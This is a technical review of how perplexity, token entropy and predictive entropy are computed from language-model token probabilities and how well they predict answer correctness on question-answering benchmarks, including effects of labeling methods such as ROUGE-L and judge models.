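# Why perplexity and token entropy are weak signals of whether a generated answer is correct

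## How to compute perplexity and token entropy for an answer

Perplexity and token entropy measure how confidently a language model wrote a piece of text. Both are calculated from the probabilities that the model assigns to words as it writes. Perplexity rises when the model gave the words in the text low probability, and token entropy rises when the model spread its probability over many possible words. Researchers use these numbers to guess whether a model's answer to a question is correct when they have no answer key. On short trivia answers, these guesses can be as good as those from methods that need much more computation, but in other settings they are no better than chance.

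Most of this research concerns open-domain question answering, which means answering factual questions on any subject, such as who wrote *Middlemarch*. In the closed-book form, the model gets the question but no documents. Question sets such as TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, include a reference answer for each question, so researchers can mark the model's answers right or wrong. People who ask a model real questions have no reference answer. A score that needs only the model's own probabilities would let them decide which answers to check, and a program could use it to decide when to withhold an answer or look up the information.

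A language model writes an answer one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. At each step, it uses the question and the tokens written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one token from that distribution, and the process repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. The model already computes these probabilities to generate the answer, so using them to score it takes almost no extra computation.

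### From token probabilities to perplexity

Write $x$ for the question, $y_1, \dots, y_L$ for the tokens of the answer, and $y_{<i}$ for the tokens before position $i$. The sequence probability of the answer is the product of its token probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Suppose a model answers the *Middlemarch* question with "George Eliot", in two tokens. It gives "George" a probability of 0.90 and then, with "George" already in place, gives "Eliot" 0.95. The sequence probability is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. (The example leaves out the token that ends the answer. Whether to count that token is already a small choice.)

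Long products of numbers below one shrink quickly towards zero, so programs add logarithms instead. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens and flipping the sign gives the average negative log-probability, and perplexity is the exponential of that average:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \ln p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right)$$

All logarithms here are natural. For "George Eliot", the two negative log-probabilities are 0.105 and 0.051, their average is 0.078, and the perplexity is 1.081. The reciprocal of this perplexity, 0.925, is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A perplexity of 1 means that every token had probability 1, and a perplexity of 2 means that the tokens were, on average, as likely as heads on a fair coin flip.

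### Surprisal, token entropy and predictive entropy

The negative log-probability of a single written token has a name of its own, surprisal. It depends on the token that the model wrote. Token entropy depends on the whole distribution at that step, and equals the average surprisal of all the tokens that could have come next, weighted by their probabilities. With $V$ for the vocabulary:

$$H_i = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x, y_{<i}) \ln p(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

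To score an answer, researchers usually take the mean of $H_i$ over its tokens.

If three tokens share all the probability at a step, with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) whichever token is drawn. The surprisal is 0.51 nats if the model writes the most likely token and 2.30 if it writes the least likely one. Perplexity is computed from the average surprisal, so drawing an unlikely token raises it. The draw affects entropy only at later steps, which depend on the text so far. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, relate entropy to the chance of an error at a given position, and surprisal to the chance that the particular token there is an error. Surprisal therefore seems better suited to judging whether a particular answer is wrong, but experiments do not always support this.

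Predictive entropy applies the same formula to whole answers:

$$\mathrm{PE}(x) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x) \ln p(y \mid x)$$

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give a toy case in which a model, asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The predictive entropy is 0.94. With a real model nobody can carry out the sum, since the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. The standard remedy is to draw $S$ answers from the model and average their negative log sequence probabilities:

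$$\widehat{\mathrm{PE}}(x) = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \ln p(y^{(s)} \mid x)$$

The estimate is noisy because rare answers with very low probabilities contribute very large terms. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, drew 200 answers per question, whereas Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 are often enough. Kuhn and colleagues also introduced semantic entropy, which is predictive entropy computed after grouping sampled answers that mean the same thing, so it too requires generating many answers to judge one.

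Predictive entropy is also computed per question, not per answer. If a model writes "Paris" on one run and "Rome" on the next, both answers get the same value, 0.94.

### Choices that change the score

Two people who report "the model's confidence" in the same answer can arrive at very different numbers. One reason is that they may combine the per-token values differently. An answer of ten tokens, each with probability 0.90, has a sequence probability of 0.35, far below the 0.855 of "George Eliot", although none of its tokens is less probable than "George". Its perplexity is 1.11, close to the 1.081 of "George Eliot". Kadavath and colleagues averaged over tokens for this reason. Their tests included programming problems, where harder problems need longer solutions, so a sum would partly have measured length.

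Kuhn and colleagues interpret averaging over tokens as assuming that an answer's expected uncertainty does not depend on its length. They think this assumption fails in some settings, such as TriviaQA, where the reference answers are short and a long answer may well be more uncertain. They add that averaging works in practice but so far has little theory behind it.

A mean can also hide one low-probability token. Three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.99 and 0.30 have a perplexity of 1.50, and three tokens with probabilities of 0.67 each have a perplexity of 1.49. The difference matters if the 0.30 falls on the name that answers the question, and a score that takes the lowest token probability, 0.30 against 0.67, distinguishes the two cases. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, found a similar pair among translations from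 Estonian. The two translations had average log-probabilities of −0.50 and −0.48, or perplexities of 1.65 and 1.62, but human raters gave the first 62 points out of 100 and the second 1 point. In the bad translation, common function words had very high probabilities and the content words had low ones. Fomicheva and colleagues therefore also tried the standard deviation of the token log-probabilities as a score. Across six language pairs, it tracked human ratings better than the mean did in three and worse in the other three.

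Another choice is which tokens to count. A model may wrap "George Eliot" in a sentence, and a model trained only to predict text may answer the question and then keep generating new questions until it reaches the length limit. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, dealt with this by instructing 30 models to answer immediately and close the answer with a brace. They then computed each score separately over the whole reply, the part before the brace, and the first token alone. They left the question's tokens out of the perplexity because some questions are more probable text than others.

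The score also depends on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so at the three-token step above the surprisal is always 0.51. Sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the same step can yield 0.51 on one run and 2.30 on the next. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, note that researchers usually compute single-answer scores on a greedy answer or on one sampled at low temperature. A problem arises when the score comes from one answer and correctness is judged on others. On programming problems, for instance, Kadavath and colleagues used the score of a greedy solution to predict whether the model could solve the problem at all, which they judged from ten sampled attempts. That is a reasonable question to ask about the problem, but the greedy solution itself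 may still be wrong.

Temperature is a number that divides the model's raw scores before the program turns them into probabilities. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the entropy drops from 0.90 to 0.59. At temperature 2, the entropy rises to 1.04. The model and the question are the same in all three cases, so a reported entropy means little without the temperature.

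### One name for several quantities

Papers use "perplexity" for different quantities and also give related quantities other names. Developers of language models mostly use the word for how well a model predicts a large body of human-written text. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, computed the perplexity of the input, reasoning that an odd-looking input may be far from anything in the training data. Santilli and colleagues and Moore and colleagues mean the perplexity of the generated answer, which is the sense that matters for judging an answer. Kadavath and colleagues take the same quantity before the exponential and call it the loss. Fomicheva and colleagues use the negative of that loss and call it translation probability.

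A score can also run in the wrong direction. Perplexity is high when the model was uncertain. Moore and colleagues describe their measure of uncertainty as one minus perplexity, but with the formula they print, that number falls as uncertainty rises. A reader who reuses such a score should first check its direction on an easy example.

"Length-normalised entropy" is worse. Malinin and Gales give two estimates that would both deserve the name:

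$$-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{L^{(s)}}\ln p(y^{(s)} \mid x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{L^{(s)}}\sum_{i=1}^{L^{(s)}} H_i^{(s)}$$

The formula on the left averages surprisals over the tokens of several sampled answers, and the formula on the right averages token entropies over the same tokens. For a single answer, which is how Malinin and Gales use them to detect errors, the left formula gives the logarithm of perplexity and the right gives mean token entropy. So "length-normalised entropy" in a paper may mean either of these two scores, which are especially important to distinguish here, or a version of one averaged over many samples. Moore and colleagues use "normalised entropy" to mean token entropy divided by its maximum possible value, the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

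Papers compute even predictive entropy in different ways, so the formula is the only safe guide to what a paper computed. Santilli and colleagues give a formula that multiplies each sampled answer's log-probability by its probability before summing. The estimate given earlier omits this weighting because likely answers already appear more often in the sample.

### How to test a score

Researchers test a likelihood score, meaning any score computed from token probabilities, by labeling answers for correctness and checking whether the scores correlate with the labels. The labels come from people, text overlap with a reference, or a judging model, and they contain errors.

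The most common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a more confident score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Here are six answers with invented perplexities.

| Answer | Perplexity | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.05 | correct |
| B | 1.06 | wrong |
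| C | 1.08 | correct |
| D | 1.60 | correct |
| E | 1.90 | wrong |
| F | 2.50 | wrong |

Three correct answers (A, C and D) and three wrong ones (B, E and F) make nine pairs. A has a lower perplexity than all three wrong answers. C and D each have a lower perplexity than E and F but a higher one than B. The correct answer therefore has the lower perplexity in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. (A tied pair would count as half.) Both exceptions involve B, a wrong answer that the model wrote with high probability.

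AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability, and taking an exponential preserves order, so the two always have the same AUROC. Sequence probability can have a different AUROC because dividing by length can reorder answers.

Calibration is a separate property. A confidence score is calibrated if answers given with confidence $p$ are correct in a share $p$ of cases:

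$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Perplexity ranges from 1 upwards, so it is not a probability and cannot be calibrated directly. Sequence probability is the probability that the model generates a particular string, which need not equal the probability that the string is true.

A score can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If three correct answers get confidences of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and three wrong ones get 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94, the AUROC is 1, but the average confidence is 0.965 and only half the answers are correct. If all six answers instead get a confidence of 0.5, the score is perfectly calibrated, but every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. When Kadavath and colleagues asked models, without worked examples, whether their own answers were true, the resulting probabilities separated right from wrong well but were poorly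 calibrated.

For somebody who wants to sort answers, AUROC is the figure to look at, and a poorly calibrated score may serve perfectly well. For somebody who wants to read "0.9" as nine chances in ten, calibration is what counts. The usual summary of it is the expected calibration error, for which a researcher sorts answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

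$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is the $m$-th bin and $n$ the number of answers. The result depends on the bins. Imagine two wrong answers with confidence 0.9 and two correct ones with confidence 0.1. In a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.5 and the error is 0. In two bins it is 0.9. Moore and colleagues avoid fixing the number of bins by hand for this reason, and use a procedure that chooses it from the data.

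Some papers instead report the prediction-rejection ratio. To compute it, a researcher replaces the model's answers with correct ones, starting with the least confident, and plots the remaining error against the share of answers replaced. Replacing answers in a random order would give a straight line. The ratio is the area between this line and the curve, divided by the same area for an ideal order that replaces the worst answers first. A ratio of 1 is perfect, 0 is equivalent to a random order, and a negative value is worse than random.

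### From speech recognition to question answering

Santilli and colleagues credit perplexity to a 1983 paper on continuous speech recognition by Lalit Bahl, Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer. Researchers moved from using these scores to rate models to using them to rate single outputs in tasks where users cannot easily check the text a machine writes, such as translation. Translation researchers call this problem quality estimation, which means predicting how good a translation is without a human translation to compare it with.

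Fomicheva and colleagues tested how well a translation model's own probabilities predict the quality of its translations. They had professional translators rate thousands of machine-translated Wikipedia sentences in each of six language pairs on a scale from 0 to 100. The average log-probability of a translation correlated with the ratings at 0.65 for Romanian to English but only 0.21 for English to German. The stronger of two systems trained on human ratings did only somewhat better, at 0.76 and 0.27. The German correlations were low because nearly all the German translations were good, which left little variation to predict.

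The plain score did worse in a second test. Fomicheva and colleagues compared Estonian sentences similar to the training data with the 500 Wikipedia sentences least similar to it. The average log-probability was −0.440 for the familiar sentences and −0.445 for the unfamiliar ones, so the model was almost equally confident on both.

Malinin and Gales compared surprisal with token entropy on speech recognition and translation, using groups of six to ten models whose probabilities they averaged. On clean recordings of read books, the prediction-rejection ratio was 0.66 for average surprisal and 0.61 for mean token entropy. The gap was much wider for English to German translation, at 0.46 against 0.28. Their explanation is that a sentence has many acceptable translations, so the distribution at each step includes many tokens that have no bearing on whether the chosen one was good. This fits the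 three-token example, but token entropy is not always the weaker signal. In Fomicheva and colleagues' data, it did better than average log-probability for Sinhala and Nepali, and worse for Estonian and Romanian.

Jiang and colleagues measured how well calibrated models are in question answering. They used multiple-choice questions and questions whose answer is a stretch of a given passage, computed the sequence probability of each candidate answer, and divided it by the total over all candidates. They left out free-form answers because a paraphrase of a correct answer is also correct, and they saw no good way to mark them. The models were overconfident, with most confidences close to 0 or 1. UnifiedQA, a model trained on many question-answering sets, had an expected calibration error of 0.095 on one group of multiple-choice tests and 0.222 on a harder test, where it answered 44% of the questions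 correctly. Further training reduced the error on the harder test to 0.144. Choosing a better temperature then reduced it to 0.075 without changing accuracy, because dividing all log-probabilities by the same number never changes which candidate ranks first.

Kadavath and colleagues then studied free-form answers, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, correct greedy answers tended to have lower average negative log-probabilities than wrong ones, and predictive entropy tended to be lower for questions the model got right. On programming problems, however, the AUROC of predictive entropy fell as models grew. The larger models solved harder problems and often wrote many different correct solutions, which raised the entropy of questions they could answer. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that predictive entropy is not a robust sign of whether a model knows an answer, especially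 for larger models.

### Who can see the token probabilities

A user who sees only the text cannot compute any of these scores. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false model output, sorts the methods by the access they need. Black-box methods need only the text, gray-box methods such as perplexity and the entropies need token probabilities, and white-box methods need the model's internal activity. Anyone who runs downloaded weights on their own machine can read the full token distribution at every step, but customers of a hosted model can use only what the provider's interface returns.

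As of September 2026, OpenAI's API reference lists log-probabilities as optional output for text replies, but not every model supports the option. According to an error message posted in a thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models, which write out working before they answer, do not support log-probabilities. The user who opened another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got them from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off, but received an empty list when they requested the answer in a fixed data format. These are users' reports about particular models, and newer ones may behave differently.

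Even where the option works, OpenAI's interface returns at most 20 candidate tokens per position. This limit doesn't affect perplexity, which needs only the probability of each token the model wrote, but it rules out computing exact token entropy. If the 20 candidates hold 90% of the probability, the remaining 10%, spread evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, would add about 1.4 nats, more than the entire entropy of the three-token example. Users of such an interface can compute the entropy of only the top candidates, as Moore and colleagues do by choice for several cut-offs between 5 and 100 tokens. The result is likely to differ most from the full entropy at the steps where the model was least certain.

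## What the benchmarks show, and how the labels distort it

An AUROC depends on both the scores and the correctness labels, so it can change when either improves. Published AUROCs for perplexity on factual questions range from 0.50 to 0.91, and perplexity doesn't account for all of that variation.

### How researchers mark answers

People can mark a few hundred answers, but benchmarks contain thousands, so researchers usually let a program compare each answer with the reference. A common choice is ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap first developed for rating summaries. It looks for the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. If that sequence has $m$ words, the answer has $n$ words and the reference has $r$, then the usual version of the measure is

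$$F = \frac{2m}{n + r}$$

and an answer counts as correct if $F$ reaches a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5. Kuhn and colleagues, for instance, used 0.5.

In an example from *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025), a model is asked when Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and replies with a correct 12-word sentence that ends in "1813". The reference is just "1813", so $F$ is 2/13, or 0.15, and the answer counts as wrong. With a one-word reference, a correct answer passes a threshold of 0.3 only if it has at most five words. The wrong answer "23 episodes" gets 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes.

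One alternative is ROUGE-L recall, which divides $m$ by $r$ alone. Extra words don't lower the score, but a model can pass by listing several answers, one of which is right. Embedding methods turn the reference and the answer into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. A judging model takes the question, the reference and the answer as input and labels the answer correct or incorrect.

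Santilli and colleagues compared seven labeling functions of these kinds. They prompted four models of about 7 billion parameters to answer questions from four datasets, with each answer a brief but complete sentence. For every answer they computed eight scores, including sequence probability, perplexity, mean token entropy and semantic entropy. Changing only the labeling function changed which scores performed best.

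Four people marked each of 450 answers from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, to test which labels could be trusted. The two judging models that agreed best with the people were a much larger Qwen model and AlignScore, a small model trained to check whether one text is consistent with another. ROUGE-L recall came next. The standard ROUGE-L and the embedding methods depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold differed between question sets. A bad threshold can give nearly every answer the same label.

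The human labels can also be wrong, because the annotators judged whether an answer meant the same as the reference and were instructed not to use their own knowledge. If a reference is out of date, the annotators and most of the scoring programs will mark a true answer wrong.

### Errors that the score and the label share

Answer length is the clearest case of an error shared by the score and the label. Sequence probability falls with almost every added token, and $F$ falls with every added word that does not match the reference. A long correct answer therefore tends to get both a low confidence score and a "wrong" label, so the score appears to have detected an error.

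A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Half of 50 short answers and half of 50 long answers are correct. A score that rates every short answer as confident and every long one as doubtful contains no information about correctness, so its AUROC is 0.5. If a labeling function marks the short answers properly but marks every long answer wrong, 25 short answers are labeled correct, while 25 short and 50 long answers are labeled wrong. The score ranks each answer labeled correct above the 50 long ones and ties it with the 25 short ones labeled wrong. Ties count as half, so the AUROC rises to (50 + 12.5)/75, or 0.83.

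Santilli and colleagues found something like this in their experiments, which included two baselines that just counted the tokens or characters in an answer. These baselines were competitive with the real scores under word-overlap and embedding labels, but came last under labels from judging models. The relative positions of sequence probability and perplexity also shifted a great deal, as one would expect if length is responsible, since only perplexity adjusts for it.

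Length is the easiest source of error to find among those that can affect both the confidence score and the correctness label. Santilli and colleagues also mention rare words, which could lower a model's confidence and reduce the answer's overlap with the reference. They warn against using the same model to compute the score and judge the answer. For example, a model that has learned a common misconception may give the false answer high probability and then mark it correct.

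Labeling errors that are independent of the score are less harmful, but they still pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Santilli and colleagues show this in their appendix, although their main text says such errors leave the AUROC noisy but unbiased. Let $a$ be the share of answers labeled correct that are really wrong, $b$ the share of answers labeled wrong that are really correct, and $A$ the true AUROC. Suppose we draw one answer from each labeled group.

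- With probability $(1-a)(1-b)$ both labels are right, and the score orders the pair properly with probability $A$.
- With probability $ab$ both labels are wrong, and the chance is $1-A$.
- Otherwise one label is wrong, so both answers are really correct or both are really wrong, and the chance is 0.5.

Adding these up gives the AUROC that the researcher observes:

$$A_{\text{obs}} - 0.5 = (1 - a - b)\,(A - 0.5)$$

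If 10% of each group is mislabeled, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. Mislabeling shrinks every AUROC's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking of the scores stays the same, apart from sampling noise, as long as $a + b$ is below 1. The AUROC values do change, so they aren't comparable across papers with labels of different quality.

### The same answers under two sets of labels

Janiak and colleagues labeled the same answers for correctness in two ways. The answers came from two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on about 11,600 questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Each answer got one label from ROUGE-L, with a threshold of 0.3, and one from GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge.

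For Mistral on Natural Questions, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the judge's labels. The paper reports a 45.9% drop, which is the difference divided by the lower figure; dividing by the higher figure gives 31.5%. Neither percentage is very informative, because random guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. Perplexity's apparent advantage over guessing fell from 0.352 to 0.084, about a quarter of its original size.

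ROUGE-L marked 7.8% of these answers correct, and the judge marked 39.0%. If the judge was right, at least 31.2 of every 92.2 answers that ROUGE-L marked wrong were correct, so $b$ in the formula for independent errors was at least 0.34. Independent errors on that scale would have lowered 0.584 to 0.56 or less, not raised it to 0.852, so the errors must have been related to the score. Length is the most obvious explanation, because the number of tokens alone had an AUROC of 0.934 under ROUGE-L and 0.634 under the judge.

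Better labels do not always lower the AUROC of perplexity. For Llama on TriviaQA, it rose from 0.733 under ROUGE-L to 0.789 under the judge. The two kinds of label were closer here, with 58.8% of answers marked correct under ROUGE-L and 71.1% under the judge. By the same calculation, independent errors would have produced an AUROC of at most 0.70 under ROUGE-L, so shared errors probably inflated that figure a little, but not enough to offset the dilution. Subtracting a fixed amount therefore cannot correct an old ROUGE-based result.

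Janiak and colleagues also checked the labels by having three annotators mark 200 of Mistral's answers to Natural Questions. Agreement with the annotators was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE-L. However, they deliberately included many answers on which the two labels disagreed. The results are therefore good evidence that the judge is usually right when it disagrees with ROUGE-L, but they don't show how often either is wrong on ordinary answers.

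No AUROC in the paper's tables is below 0.5, even for scores that barely work, which suggests that some scores may have been reversed to get the higher value. For Mistral, perplexity had a negative correlation with length (−0.42), so longer answers tended to have lower perplexity, and ROUGE-L tends to mark longer answers wrong. This suggests that the answers marked wrong had lower perplexity than the ones marked correct, which would give an AUROC below 0.5 in the normal direction. If so, the 0.852 comes from treating low perplexity as a sign of error. The effect of the labels would be just as real, but the figure would not show that low perplexity predicted which answers were marked correct.

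Janiak and colleagues compared perplexity with answer length for each model on three question sets, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Under the judge's labels, token count had a higher AUROC than perplexity in all six settings for Mistral, while perplexity had the higher AUROC in all six for Llama. Length does seem to carry some information about correctness, since wrong answers tended to be longer even by the judge's labels.

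### Results with judging models

In *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mark the answers instead of using word overlap. They tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and scored greedy answers. On TriviaQA, perplexity had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy for every model (0.86 to 0.89, compared with 0.82 to 0.84). On Natural Questions, semantic entropy was higher for every model (0.74 to 0.81, compared with 0.70 to 0.76 for perplexity). On WebQuestions, a third set of factual questions, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.72. It was clearly below semantic entropy for three models and within 0.002 of it for the other three.

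The ranking also depends a little on the measure. By the prediction-rejection ratio, perplexity beat semantic entropy on Natural Questions for two of the six models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Perplexity is also much faster to compute. For Llama-2-7B on Natural Questions, it added 0.13 seconds to the time needed to generate all the answers, while semantic entropy added 1,421 seconds.

Cao and colleagues tested their own method, which starts from sequence probability. At each step, it adds the probabilities of tokens with similar meanings, such as "TV" and "television", to the probability of the written token. It finds these tokens by sorting the model's vocabulary into 16,000 groups in advance. It also adds the probabilities of tokens that match the beginning of the text that follows, such as "tele" when the model wrote "television". They also ran an experiment in which they removed these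 additions, which is useful here because the method with both removed is plain sequence probability.

Plain sequence probability had a higher AUROC than perplexity on Natural Questions for all six models, by 0.025 to 0.040. On TriviaQA the two were within 0.01 of each other. Dividing by length therefore lowered the AUROC on Natural Questions, which fits the doubts of Kuhn and colleagues about averaging over tokens. Adding the probabilities of similar tokens raised the AUROC by another 0.03 to 0.06 on Natural Questions but only 0.01 to 0.02 on TriviaQA. The models seem to have split their probability among different ways of writing the same thing more often on Natural Questions.

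This explains only part of the difference between the two question sets. Averaged over the six models, the AUROC of sequence probability was 0.120 higher on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions, and including the similar tokens reduced the gap only to 0.095. But the method groups only single tokens and misses equivalent phrases with different structures, so the full effect of wording may be larger.

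*OpenHalDet*, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, covers 17 datasets. It uses GPT-4o-mini for the labels and excludes cases where the model declined to answer. In the main tests on four models, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91 on TriviaQA and beat semantic entropy for all four. On HotpotQA, where the model gets several passages and must combine facts from them, perplexity's AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.64. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it was 0.56 to 0.69.

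The table below collects results for perplexity and semantic entropy. "Examples" means the number of worked question-and-answer pairs in the prompt.

| Questions | Model | Prompt | Labels | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B | 1 example | GPT-4.1 | 0.865 | 0.823 | Cao and colleagues |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 1 example | GPT-4.1 | 0.872 | 0.839 | Cao and colleagues |
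| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-14B | 1 example | GPT-4.1 | 0.881 | 0.832 | Cao and colleagues |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | no examples | ROUGE-L | 0.733 | 0.769 | Janiak and colleagues |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | no examples | GPT-4o-mini | 0.789 | 0.832 | Janiak and colleagues |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5 examples | GPT-4o-mini | 0.826 | 0.849 | Janiak and colleagues |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B-Instruct | no examples | ROUGE-L | 0.843 | 0.726 | Janiak and colleagues |
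| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B-Instruct | no examples | GPT-4o-mini | 0.627 | 0.707 | Janiak and colleagues |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 5 examples | GPT-4o-mini | 0.637 | 0.765 | Janiak and colleagues |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | chat format | GPT-4o-mini, refusals left out | 0.910 | 0.709 | Li and colleagues |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | chat format | GPT-4o-mini, refusals left out | 0.788 | 0.702 | Li and colleagues |
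| TriviaQA | Qwen3-14B | chat format | GPT-4o-mini, refusals left out | 0.780 | 0.714 | Li and colleagues |
| Natural Questions | Llama-3-8B | 5 examples | GPT-4.1 | 0.705 | 0.756 | Cao and colleagues |
| Natural Questions | Mistral-7B | 5 examples | GPT-4.1 | 0.712 | 0.754 | Cao and colleagues |
| Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | no examples | ROUGE-L | 0.709 | 0.778 | Janiak and colleagues |
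| Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | no examples | GPT-4o-mini | 0.700 | 0.742 | Janiak and colleagues |
| Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5 examples | GPT-4o-mini | 0.767 | 0.730 | Janiak and colleagues |
| Natural Questions | Mistral-7B-Instruct | no examples | ROUGE-L | 0.852 | 0.836 | Janiak and colleagues |
| Natural Questions | Mistral-7B-Instruct | no examples | GPT-4o-mini | 0.584 | 0.729 | Janiak and colleagues |
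| Natural Questions | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 5 examples | GPT-4o-mini | 0.632 | 0.734 | Janiak and colleagues |
| SQuAD | Mistral-7B-Instruct | no examples | GPT-4o-mini | 0.500 | 0.701 | Janiak and colleagues |
| HotpotQA, with passages | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | chat format | GPT-4o-mini, refusals left out | 0.643 | 0.612 | Li and colleagues |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | chat format | GPT-4o-mini, refusals left out | 0.616 | 0.551 | Li and colleagues |

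### What could explain the spread

Chance partly explains the results on the small datasets. Li and colleagues estimated how much their figures would vary with a different sample of test answers. For Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, with 1,964 answers, the 95% interval for perplexity ran from 0.81 to 0.85. On TruthfulQA, with 154 answers, it ran from 0.46 to 0.64, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing.

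At least one cell in their results must be far smaller. All 17 AUROCs for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA are rounded multiples of 1/128. Comparing 64 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, with ties counted as half, would produce this pattern. Eight correct answers and eight wrong ones, for example, would give 64 pairs. Perplexity's AUROC of 0.53 in that cell is therefore very weak evidence of how well it separates correct answers from wrong ones.

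Li and colleagues also choose the direction of each score after seeing the test labels, so none of their AUROCs is below 0.5. This inflates the AUROCs of weak scores on small datasets. With 77 correct and 77 wrong answers, an uninformative score would average an AUROC of about 0.54 if the researcher always reported the better direction. An AUROC of 0.56 on TruthfulQA is hardly distinguishable from that.

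Neither chance nor the choice of question set can explain the large differences on TriviaQA. In the most striking comparison, Janiak and colleagues and Li and colleagues both tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, yet perplexity had an AUROC of 0.789 in one study (without examples) and 0.910 in the other.

One difference is that Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. A model can decline to answer in a stock phrase that it writes with high probability, and the refusal would then have the low perplexity of a confident answer. But the model refused only 39 of the 3,842 TriviaQA questions. Even if every refusal had scored as more confident than every correct answer, leaving them out would have raised the AUROC only to 0.82. The rest of the gap must come from something else, perhaps the prompt, the wording of the instructions to the judge, or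 the selection of questions, none of which either paper tests.

Refusals could matter much more on Natural Questions. With five examples in the prompt, the same model refused 692 of the 3,610 questions, and these refusals made up about 27% of the answers that the judge marked as wrong. An AUROC on that set therefore depends in part on how confidently the model writes "I don't know".

Under the judge's labels, adding five examples to the prompt raised the AUROC of perplexity by between 0.01 and 0.14 for both models on all three question sets that Janiak and colleagues used. The example answers were very short, such as "Paris", so a likely reason is that the models wrote fewer words unrelated to the facts. But the examples also changed the answers, which confounds the comparison. Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 43% to 29%, largely because of the refusals.

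How well perplexity works also depends on the model, and nobody has isolated the reasons. With five examples and the judge's labels, perplexity scored an average of 0.784 for Llama and 0.635 for Mistral over the three question sets. Model size does not explain the differences in any simple way. On TriviaQA, Li and colleagues found that perplexity scored 0.83 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 0.91 for one with 8 billion and 0.79 for one with 70 billion.

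The papers differ most on Mistral-7B. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.872 on TriviaQA for Cao and colleagues, and 0.637 for Janiak and colleagues with five examples. Cao and colleagues apparently used the base model, which is trained only to predict text, while Janiak and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version. The further training could plausibly explain the gap, but the groups also used different prompts and judges. Perplexity's scores for the two Llama models in the same papers are much closer, at 0.865 and 0.826, so whatever lowered its score for Mistral did not have the same effect on every instruction-tuned model.

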